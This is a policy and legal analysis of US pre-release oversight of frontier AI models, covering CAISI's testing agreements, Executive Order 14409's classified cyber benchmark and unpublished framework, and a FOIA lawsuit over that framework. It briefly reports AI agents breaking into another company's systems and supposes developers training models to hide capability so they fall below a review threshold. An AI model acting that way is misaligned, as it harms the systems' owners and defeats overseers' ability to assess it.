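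The developer could not recover everything either, because officials would remember what they had learned and federal records law might prevent CAISI from deleting its files on request. The Trade Secrets Act would still apply to the officials. A developer that wanted more protection, such as the return of its documents, would need an enforceable clause in the agreement.

A developer might hesitate to withdraw from its agreement because the government can put pressure on it in other ways. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take down Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and its public version, Fable, because officials were concerned that users could get around the safeguards. The models later returned. Anthropic already had a testing agreement, but this did not prevent the takedown. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline,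 but Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision.

If a CAISI employee told a friend at one of a developer's rivals the thresholds at which the developer's safety filter blocks a request, the Justice Department could prosecute the employee, and the developer might have a trade secret claim against the rival.

The developer would have a harder time getting compensation from the government. In the Monsanto case, the company had a possible claim only for data it submitted while the pesticide law expressly promised confidentiality. A confidentiality clause in an MOU might count as such a promise, but without one the developer would have a weak case.

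The law protects a developer's secrets more than it protects CAISI's access, because an official who leaks those secrets can go to prison, while a developer that withdraws faces no known legal penalty under its agreement.

### The halt to CAISI's public reports

In June 2026, White House officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented Executive Order 14409, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI could continue testing models and working with other agencies. The Gizmodo article summarizes a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June by Amrith Ramkumar, which relied on unnamed sources.

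The directive came amid growing concern that people could use models such as Mythos to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. This is a reasonable reason to withhold some results, since a report that ranks models by their ability to find software flaws could help a criminal choose one. The concern is a weaker reason to stop every report, because CAISI could leave out dangerous details and still tell the public whether a model's safeguards worked. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but that does not explain the halt.

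CNN's account suggests wider restrictions. Gold's sources said the White House had told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and not to meet with other agencies. This is hard to reconcile with the Journal's report that CAISI would keep working with those agencies. The two accounts may describe different points in a dispute that was still going on.

Members of Congress from both parties objected. In a letter of 26 June, Republican senator Budd (2026) asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. He also supported a role for the NSA in testing.

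Despite the halt, NIST's website in July carried CAISI and the UK institute's preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The assessment found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited this finding in a letter to Lutnick on 13 August. He complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although it was supposed to publish such evaluations "as appropriate" under the AI Action Plan. He asked Lutnick, by 1 September, to justify the restrictions and the removal of the May announcement.

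Under a private evaluator's NDA, the developer usually decides what the evaluator may publish. The White House, however, can block a CAISI report even if the developer is willing to have it published. The public does not know whether the agreements also let developers block reports. If they do, a report on an American model needs approval from both the developer and the White House, and both may have reasons to avoid bad news.

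### The dispute over CAISI's independence

The argument over publication was part of a larger fight about who should test AI models. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, reports that the administration was considering a bigger role for the intelligence agencies in May 2026, and that one person described the resulting contest between Commerce officials and national security aides as a "knife fight". Some officials wanted to route testing through the NSA. Others told CNN that only CAISI had the right staff, and that the NSA's rules for sensitive information would complicate the work.

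CAISI was poorly placed to defend itself because it had roughly 30 staff, little money and frequent changes of leadership. In April, the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Many people attributed the decision to hostility towards Anthropic, his former employer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the director of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

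In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made. Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI six months earlier, so the Commerce Department had agreed to at least some White House control.

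The Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. By then the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It still had no permanent director and was not publishing its research. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI.

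Critics worry that the White House could politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that it might alter or tone down CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would lead such policy. An informal reporting line makes the problem worse, because outsiders cannot easily find out who gave an instruction or whether CAISI's staff objected.

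Supporters of the move expect it to give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more funding. They have a fair argument, since CAISI's technical work seems to have had little influence on senior officials' decision in the Mythos episode. However, CAISI's leaders could brief the White House without being managed by it, and the case for closer coordination does not justify showing the public less.

None of these reports describes a case in which the White House changed a finding. Critics worry that this could happen, and the halt to publication makes it harder to check. If CAISI published its results regularly, outsiders could at least compare them with those of the UK institute and private evaluators, and ask about any differences.

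Even before these changes, CAISI was not strongly independent. It belongs to a department whose main mission is economic growth, its director serves under a political appointee, and no statute sets out its role. A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would write CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year, double its regular funding. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Obernolte thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million, and Kratsios agrees that it could use more resources.

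A legal mandate would make CAISI harder to abolish or sideline, and a larger budget would help it hire people who could earn far more at the companies it tests. Neither change would necessarily let CAISI publish a report the White House wanted to withhold. To make that possible, Congress would have to specify which findings CAISI must release and who may remove material from them.

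## Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

The White House halted CAISI's public reports while it was putting Executive Order 14409 into effect. The order gave the government a second way to see models before release. CAISI's agreements cover several kinds of risk, whereas the order's review programme concerns models' ability to carry out or defend against cyberattacks. The director of the NSA has the most authority over the programme. The order is public, but the White House has not published the rules for carrying it out, which it calls a voluntary framework.

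### What section 3 requires

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. A few weeks earlier, the administration had withdrawn a previous version after technology executives had already gathered at the White House for the signing. Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) note in *New AI Executive Order*, a client briefing from the law firm Jenner & Block, that the review period fell from 90 days to 30.

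The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text of the order. Section 3 gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments until 1 August to create a test and a framework. The Defense Department acts through the NSA, and Homeland Security through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The three departments had to consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director, the White House science adviser and the director of NIST.

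Section 3(a) requires the departments to develop a "classified benchmarking process" that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The threshold is also classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

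The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Defense Department. The Commerce Department is not on this list, so CAISI has no guaranteed say in the determination, though it can influence the design of the process through NIST.

The clause could mean that the director only sets the threshold, or that the director also decides whether each model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adopts the second reading and objects that one official would set and apply the standard, with no outside expert able to catch errors.

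Under the framework described in Section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered, give the government early access to a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will receive the model before general release. The order's stated aims for the partner scheme are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

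Section 3(c) provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. This is a smaller concession than it seems, because the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without statutory authority, as the law and policy journal Just Security points out. The clause also limits only section 3, so it does not affect the government's other powers, such as export controls.

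### When the 30 days run

Under section 3(b)(ii), the government has access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describe this correctly. Many press accounts instead describe the 30 days as a period before public release, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), and some of Axios' reports.

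The difference affects how long the public waits. Suppose a developer gives the government a model on 1 March and the government uses the whole period. Trusted partners could then receive the model on 31 March. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners for 13 days, from 26 June to 9 July 2026. A partner stage of the same length would put the public release on 13 April, 43 days after the government got access. The order sets no maximum for the partner stage, so the wait could be longer.

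It also leaves gaps in the first stage. De Mooy (2026), a governance consultant, argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the release of GPT-5.6 showed that nobody had defined when the period starts, what would justify extending it, or what happens when it ends. De Mooy wants the developer to be free to release the model at the end of the period unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. The unpublished framework may settle some of these points.

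### Protection for what developers hand over

Section 3(b)(ii) makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but does not define any of them. Confidentiality and nondisclosure rules would normally limit whom officials may tell about a model. Cybersecurity rules would protect the systems that hold the model from outside attackers, while insider-risk rules would deal with people who have authorized access, such as an analyst who copies a model's outputs to sell. Intellectual-property terms might stop an agency from passing a developer's methods to a contractor that competes with that developer.

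Limits on use could be the hardest to agree on, because some of the agencies reviewing a model may also want to use it. According to the Congressional Research Service, Trump issued a national security memorandum three days after the order, telling agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff. A model that is very good at finding software flaws would be useful to the NSA for spying as well as defence. A developer might accept a month of testing but object if the agency used the model in an operation during that month. Foreign developers have a further reason to hesitate because, as Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes, they would be submitting their models to an American signals intelligence agency.

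Cooper and colleagues see public disclosure requests and foreign espionage as the two main ways a developer's information could spread further. They advise developers to insist on legal and technical assurances before providing a model. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of several companies' models could attract attackers. It also expects participating companies to face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-teaming results.

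A developer whose secrets leaked could not rely on the order alone, because section 5(c) says that the order creates no right enforceable against the government or its employees. The developer would need to rely on other law, including the Trade Secrets Act, or on an express promise of confidentiality like the one in the Monsanto case. It is not publicly known whether the framework includes such a promise.

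### What Axios learned about the framework

Officials met companies at the White House on 4 August to review the framework. Axios then reported several details of the unpublished text, citing unnamed people familiar with the meetings. It was unclear at the time whether the text was final, because a White House official had said the day before that the framework was complete, while Forlini described the document under review as a draft.

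According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art" or a national security risk. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who gave the same account.

If these accounts are accurate, the framework's definition differs from the order's. Under section 3(a), coverage depends on advanced cyber capabilities, and the order does not exclude open models, whose weights anyone can download. The reported definition excludes open models and refers to "national security risks", which could include dangers other than hacking. A developer that knew only the order could therefore misjudge whether its model was covered, even if it learned the threshold.

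*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exclusion. Reportedly, nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models after their release. A practical argument for this is that a government cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. But it could still test an open model before release, when testing would matter most. Nolan points out that the exclusion also applies to models from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which are among those that worry Washington most.

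During the review, models would be stored in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Axios also reported that "employees" would have limited access, but didn't say whose employees. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff, which would be a significant restriction because companies often use new models internally before releasing them. It seems more likely to mean government staff, because the order's insider-risk requirements apply to the government's access, but only the framework's text could settle the question.

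Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they would release. This reduces the risk of testing the wrong version, but it also lets a developer use the model internally for some time before any official sees it. An unreleased model was involved when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in 2026. A review just before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

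No single office would run the review. Cairncross, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were leading the work together, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a Chinese business news report. A developer with a complaint about how officials had handled its model might not know which of them to approach.

### How officials choose trusted partners

The public knows even less about the partner scheme than about the review. Axios' sources could not say which organisations would qualify or whether any foreign government would. Britain did not respond to Axios' questions for *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, and the European Union declined to comment. Whether foreign governments qualify matters to allies, especially given a request that developers test models in the United States before the UK.

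De Mooy put the number of organisations with access at roughly 100 in early August and found no published criteria for choosing them. Early access is valuable. A bank, for example, can use a model with strong hacking abilities to find flaws in its own software before criminals get a similar tool. It may also get a head start on competitors in ordinary work.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, gives a hypothetical example of abuse in which officials secretly accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and reject its Democratic counterpart. There is no evidence that anyone has done this. But if officials publish neither the list of partners nor the criteria, a rejected organisation cannot tell whether it was treated fairly. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST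 to publish criteria based on what partners do.

### Which reasons for secrecy apply

People often discuss the programme as if it were one secret. It involves at least three, which have different legal protections.

| What is secret | Its status | Who may see it | Main reason for secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cyber benchmark and threshold | Classified | Cleared officials, and developers and researchers "as appropriate" | The tests could help attackers, reveal what the government knows, or let developers train models to pass |
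| The framework's rules | Unclassified but unpublished | Companies that take part | Some passages may describe how and where the government stores models |
| Developers' models, safeguards and internal results | Confidential under the order, and often trade secrets | Government reviewers, and trusted partners for some of it | Competitors could copy them and criminals could misuse them |

The case for classifying the benchmark questions is strong. A good test of hacking ability may contain working attacks, and the results could show foreign governments which weaknesses the United States has found. The case for classifying the threshold is less clear. A developer could keep its model just below a public threshold, perhaps by training the model to hide some of its ability. But while the threshold is secret, developers may not know in advance whether their models are covered, as Ropes & Gray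 notes, and outsiders cannot comment on where officials set it.

De Mooy suggests a compromise modeled on export controls. For decades, the government published the encryption key lengths and computer speeds at which its rules applied but kept its methods of assessing the technology classified. An AI equivalent could list the kinds of cyber capability that trigger a review.

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, would be easier to measure. Earlier US proposals used 10²⁶ operations as a threshold, and the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. But a developer can use efficient methods or further training to make a model much more capable without crossing such a threshold. De Mooy therefore thinks any published number should serve only as an initial screen, alongside tests of what the model can do.

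The developers' material also needs protection, as in any pre-release test, but this is a poor reason to withhold the framework. Publishing a rule that reviewers must log every use of a model, for example, would not expose the model's weights or safeguards. Developers might even benefit from public rules, because they could cite a rule when an official ignored it.

Passages in the rules that identify a secure facility or explain its defences could reasonably stay secret. It is much harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing the maximum length of a review, the criteria for trusted partners or how to appeal.

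### Whether participation is voluntary

Keeping the rules private is easier to justify if companies can ignore them. The White House describes the programme as voluntary, and the order's text supports that description, but events in the weeks after Trump signed the order gave companies reason to doubt it.

The export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable came on 12 June, and the shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to De Mooy. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, and told customers that the government had requested this. The company said it had told the government who the partners were, while 高 reported that officials had to approve each one. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, a day after Axios reported that the administration had approved the release.

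Critics with different politics concluded that the government had created a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said so in June, and the Center for American Progress made a similar argument after the August meeting. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called the arrangement a "soft compliance" system in 高's report. Ji thinks a company can't realistically refuse once the White House considers its model a national security risk.

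These episodes show that the government can delay a release, but they are weaker evidence about the framework, which was not finished when they happened. A different administration might also have intervened in Anthropic's case. No developer is known to have declined to take part in the finished framework, so outsiders cannot say what would happen to one that did. Even without a threat, a developer might prefer to join. Cooper and colleagues point out that a company that declined testing could face criticism if its model later harmed national security.

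### The argument over publishing the rules

The White House has given little public explanation for withholding the framework. An official confirmed to Axios that the administration had met its deadline and was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which had commented on a draft. Asked about publication, the official said that something being unclassified does not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official thereby confirmed that classification is not the reason for withholding the framework, but gave no other reason.

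Cairncross has said that officials were trying to balance rapid innovation with securing systems and keeping the technology away from adversaries (Starks 2026, *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*). In October he warned against overregulation and called for closer work with industry (Starks 2026, *National cyber director*). A voluntary programme fits these broader aims, but they do not explain why its rules must be private.

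A column in Semafor makes a better case for confidentiality, arguing that the main value of early access is to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, for attack and defence, which any government would want to keep private. The science of testing is also immature, so officials may have little to hide yet. One could add that officials can quickly revise private rules that don't work, and that companies may be more candid if their objections stay private.

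The argument about a head start applies mainly to the benchmark and to what officials learn from the models. The argument about immature science might even support publishing the rules, since outside researchers could find mistakes in them. Secrecy would also do little to stop developers from designing models to avoid review, because the companies most likely to build covered models have already seen the rules.

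*White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* (Rocco) reports that Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares the framework to banking. He argues that outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation, and that customers need to know their banks must meet strong standards. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the secrecy "baffling". Carson's comparison is imperfect because banking rules are compulsory and the framework does not certify that a model is safe. It fits better if companies cannot realistically refuse a review, or if they advertise that their models have passed one.

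Smaller developers have more immediate complaints. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework, though other reports put the number above ten. Some companies that work with open models do not know whether they could submit one, or what would happen if they did. They fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Others noted that exemption could help companies trying to catch up by sparing them delays. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September a coalition from the left and right called for the framework's publication.

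The exemption may well help some small developers, but secrecy makes it harder for them to plan. A start-up that expects to train a powerful closed model next year needs to know whether to allow a month for government review. It may not know whom to ask, whereas OpenAI can ask the officials it already works with.

Some critics want Congress to take over the decision. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the August meeting to ask what standards it was using, according to 高. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier models so that people can see and question the agency's work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the closed process could become more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach.

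De Mooy proposes publishing annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, along with prompt notice of any restriction. Congress could use the annual figures to see whether reviews regularly ran over 30 days or whether officials reviewed some companies' models more slowly than others'. The figures would not reveal to a thief when a particular unreleased model was on government servers. The proposal seems a reasonable minimum, and the White House has not explained why it would be unsafe.

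The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News reported on it, and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. There appears to have been no report of its release by early December. On 30 September, six developers signed a separate commitment with the White House on independent audits and internal controls, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). People who want to read the framework have sued under FOIA for records the government has withheld.

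## The freedom of information lawsuit over the framework

The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit whose stated mission is to stop American democracy from declining into a more authoritarian form of government, is suing to obtain the framework. Its case, *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*, relies on FOIA, which lets agencies withhold a record only if one of nine exemptions covers it. On 30 October 2026 the government refused to release the framework or any of the other records it had listed.

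### From the request to the refusal

On 7 August, Protect Democracy sent the same request to four agencies: the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) covers the framework and GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which agencies and AI companies coordinate on software vulnerabilities. For each, the group asked for the text or terms, the companies involved and the legal authority. It also asked for expedited processing, which agencies must grant or refuse within ten days.

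ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the export-control bureau and the Treasury did not answer in time, and the science office asked the group to submit its request another way.

Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, three days before the ordinary deadline for three of the agencies, so its case depended at first on urgency. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argued that new models were passing through the review every few weeks, and that Congress would soon decide whether to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, on which GOLD EAGLE relied. It also quoted people who had to make decisions without seeing the rules. Josh Becker, a California state senator, said his legislature could not harmonise its own AI bill with a framework it was unable to read.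 Griff Bohm, who invests in companies that check AI systems, said investors can price a burdensome regime but not one whose rules they cannot know. Protect Democracy (2026) asked the judge to order the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and, by the end of that month, to hand over the records and a list of anything withheld.

The science office made its first release within two weeks, producing 132 pages that were almost entirely redacted. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, reviewed them in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) and learned little except that Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. The pages did not disclose the framework's rules, the trusted partners or the legal basis for the programme.

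On 15 September the two sides filed a joint status report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. The group no longer asked which developers took part in the reviews or which companies had joined GOLD EAGLE. A narrower request is usually faster to process, but it also limits which records the group can obtain through the lawsuit.

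ONCD answered for all four agencies on 30 October. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* presented the refusal as coming despite the September agreement, but an agency that agrees to process records can still claim exemptions.

### What the index shows

ONCD sent a Vaughn index with its letter, which describes each withheld record and the reason for withholding it, so that the requester can contest the decision without seeing the record. Protect Democracy posted both documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index, which covers 30 records and 60 pages.

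| Record | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, including discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming trusted partners | 46 in total | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

This count does not appear to include the 132 pages released in September, probably because the science office processed them under the broader request.

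The earliest message naming partners is from the day before OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group, and more than a month before the date on the framework, so officials were settling who could have early access before they had finished the rules. The government also said it derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists submitted to ONCD. This fits the earlier report that officials had to approve each of OpenAI's partners, though it doesn't show how closely officials examined the partners.

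The government pointed only to the draft order for the legal authority behind both programmes, and that draft predates the signed order by nine days. The index lists neither a final legal analysis nor any GOLD EAGLE terms. A reader might have expected a final analysis, although a truly voluntary programme may not need much legal authority. The agencies may never have written such documents, or may not have found them, or another agency may hold them.

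### Exemptions 1, 3 and 5

The government needs only one valid exemption to withhold a passage. To get any of the framework's text, Protect Democracy must therefore defeat all three claimed exemptions for at least some passages.

Exemption 1 covers classified information. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for Washington, restated in a privacy group's case that the information must meet the criteria of Executive Order 13526, the general order on classification, and that officials must have classified it properly under it. ONCD wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Under the order, information is top secret if its disclosure could cause "exceptionally grave damage" and secret if it could cause "serious damage". ONCD's phrase matches neither definition, so it doesn't show which level officials assigned. Judges seldom overrule the executive on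 whether a disclosure would be harmful, so this is the government's strongest exemption if officials followed the correct procedure.

Exemption 3 covers information that another statute requires or allows an agency to withhold. The government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Protect Democracy thought Congress needed to see the records before it could sensibly renew that law. The Act forbids agencies to release "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share with the government under it. An indicator is information needed to identify a threat, such as a description of a security flaw, and a defensive measure is a technique for detecting or stopping a threat.

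Seven pages of rules written by officials, or a list of organisations with early access to a model, seem unlikely to fit either definition. The government might argue that some passages describe vulnerabilities, or that giving defenders early access is a defensive measure. But the Act protects information that companies share with the government, and the framework went from the government to the companies. Congress letting the Act lapse would probably not help Protect Democracy, because the Act would still protect information shared before it expired.

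Exemptions 1 and 3 sometimes depend on the same question. The Justice Department's *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025) summarises an intelligence case in which both depended on whether disclosure would expose intelligence activities, sources or methods. In Protect Democracy's case they raise separate questions, so the government could lose on the cybersecurity statute (Exemption 3) and still win on classification (Exemption 1).

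Exemption 5 covers memoranda and letters within or between agencies that the government could withhold from an opponent in ordinary litigation. ONCD cited the privileges for internal deliberation, legal advice from a lawyer to a client, and communications with the president or close advisers. The draft order fits these privileges well because it predates the decision and includes discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel.

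The framework is harder for the government to withhold. The Supreme Court held in 1975 that the deliberative process privilege does not protect an agency's "working law", the rules it actually applies. In 2001 the Court also refused to treat letters from outside parties pursuing their own interests as internal to an agency. That ruling may matter here because officials went over the framework with AI companies on 4 August. The government could answer that the companies saw only a draft, as Forlini reported, but an official had already called the framework complete.

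The privilege for presidential communications can cover final documents too. In *America First Legal Foundation v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (2023), a case in the Washington district court, agencies withheld entire plans that White House staff had used to prepare advice for the president. In 2013, however, a judge on that court ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that the government had circulated well beyond the president's advisers. The framework seems closer to the directive, because it is meant to tell outsiders how a programme works.

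### Exemption 4 and the *Argus Leader* test

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, along with commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from a person and that is privileged or confidential. A company counts as a person for this purpose, but a federal agency does not.

The Supreme Court explained what "confidential" means in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamps. The lower courts applied a 1974 test, which asked whether disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm, and ordered the release. The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary.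 Three justices would still have required genuine harm to the owner's business.

This test is easier for an AI developer to meet than the definition of a trade secret. Even a bad safety result can be confidential if the developer keeps such results private and officials promise to do the same. The remaining questions are whether the result is commercial and where the agency got it.

If a developer gave officials an unpublished score showing that its model completed 60% of a simulated cyberattack, the score would probably qualify for Exemption 4, especially since Executive Order 14409 calls for confidentiality terms. It would stop qualifying once the developer published it in a safety report. If government testers measured the score themselves, Exemption 4 would be hard to apply because the government would not have obtained the figure from the company. The government might still be able to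 withhold any part that would reveal what the company had told it. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit let the Federal Aviation Administration withhold material from its review of Boeing's 737 MAX on similar grounds, although officials had publicly promised transparency.

A complete customer list is typical confidential business information. The 28 messages are less straightforward, because officials wrote them and the names record a government decision about who gets access. The government argues that it derived the names from customer lists, in an attempt to connect them to information it obtained from companies. That argument would be weaker for any partner that had announced its own early access. In another 2023 case, about suppliers of an execution drug, the D.C. Circuit held that information isn't commercial merely because its release would have commercial consequences. ONCD would therefore need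 to show more than that a partner might lose business.

Of the three, agreement terms have the least certain claim to Exemption 4. A price or technical condition that a developer proposed in confidence could qualify. A clause that the government offers to every company looks like the government's own information, and courts have treated jointly negotiated terms inconsistently. ONCD did not claim Exemption 4 for the framework itself, so it is not arguing that the seven pages contain a company's confidential information.

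Since 2016, agencies have also had to show that they reasonably foresee harm to an interest the exemption protects, unless another law forbids disclosure. The Office of the National Cyber Director's *2025 Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2026) states that the office's response letters confirm it has considered this standard. The newspaper's request in *Argus Leader* predated the rule. Some courts have since read the rule to require harm to the company's commercial interests under Exemption 4. This partly restores the harm requirement that the Supreme Court removed in that case.

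### How a company can block a release

A company that wants to stop an agency from releasing its information can file a reverse-FOIA suit. FOIA itself gives the company no right to secrecy, because its exemptions generally allow an agency to withhold records but don't require it to. The company sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful or arbitrary agency decisions, and usually argues that the Trade Secrets Act forbids the release.

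An executive order from 1987 requires agencies to have procedures for warning companies before releasing their confidential information. If ONCD decided to release the messages naming OpenAI's partners, for example, it would normally notify OpenAI and give it time to object. If ONCD rejected the objections, it would have to explain why in writing and announce a release date. OpenAI could then ask a judge for an emergency order blocking the release, since disclosure can't be undone. The judge would mainly review the reasons and evidence that ONCD had when it made its decision, so a company that sends a vague objection may find it hard to improve its case later.

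A trusted partner might have more to lose from a release than the developer. For example, a bank on the list may not want hackers to know which model it uses to look for flaws in its software. But the warning of a release goes to the company that submitted the information, so the bank might hear about it only if the developer passes it on.

Companies can also join a requester's lawsuit. In *Argus Leader*, the Department of Agriculture lost at trial and chose not to appeal, so a trade association for food retailers took over the defence and won. An AI developer could try the same if ONCD stopped defending its refusal. For now, developers have little reason to sue because the government is withholding everything.

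### Unclassified in August, withheld as classified in October

The government's use of Exemption 1 for the framework is surprising, because a White House official implied in August that the framework was unclassified. In its complaint, Protect Democracy relies on that remark and on the wording of Executive Order 14409, and states that it is not requesting classified information.

The two positions could be reconciled if the official was speaking loosely, or about most of the framework rather than all of it. A few passages might be classified, such as those describing where the government stores models or when a model becomes covered. That would justify redacting those passages, but FOIA also requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from exempt material. ONCD says it cannot separate anything, which is a strong claim about a document whose title it has already disclosed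 and whose main elements appear in a public order.

There may also be two versions of the framework. Officials could have shown companies an unclassified text on 4 August and kept a classified one dated 31 July. If the companies did see the 31 July text and it was already classified, everyone present should have had a security clearance.

Officials might have classified the framework after Protect Democracy asked for it. Executive Order 13526 allows this if the information has not been officially released to the public, but a senior official must take part in or direct the decision for each document. The order also lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something that the separate facts do not. Finally, the government may have claimed an exemption that does not apply, whether by mistake or to strengthen its position in court.

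The public evidence does not favour any one of these explanations. The document's classification markings, and a sworn statement of who classified it and when, would help decide between them. The August remark alone is unlikely to defeat Exemption 1, because courts normally require an official, documented disclosure of the same information, and the speaker was anonymous.

### Where the case stands

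Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by 6 November, and there appears to have been none by early December. Usually, both sides next ask the judge to decide without a trial. In *Center for Public Integrity v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2020), a group seeking records about military aid to Ukraine won an injunction and received about 292 pages with redactions. The parties then litigated whether the redactions were lawful. Protect Democracy has reached the same kind of dispute after receiving even less unredacted text.

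The judge could require a more detailed explanation from ONCD or read the seven pages in private. If the government lost on some passages, the public might learn how the framework defines a covered model, how long a review can last and whether there are written criteria for choosing partners. If the government had to release the 28 messages, they could show which organisations got early access and when. An appeal could delay either release, and officials might have replaced the July text by then.

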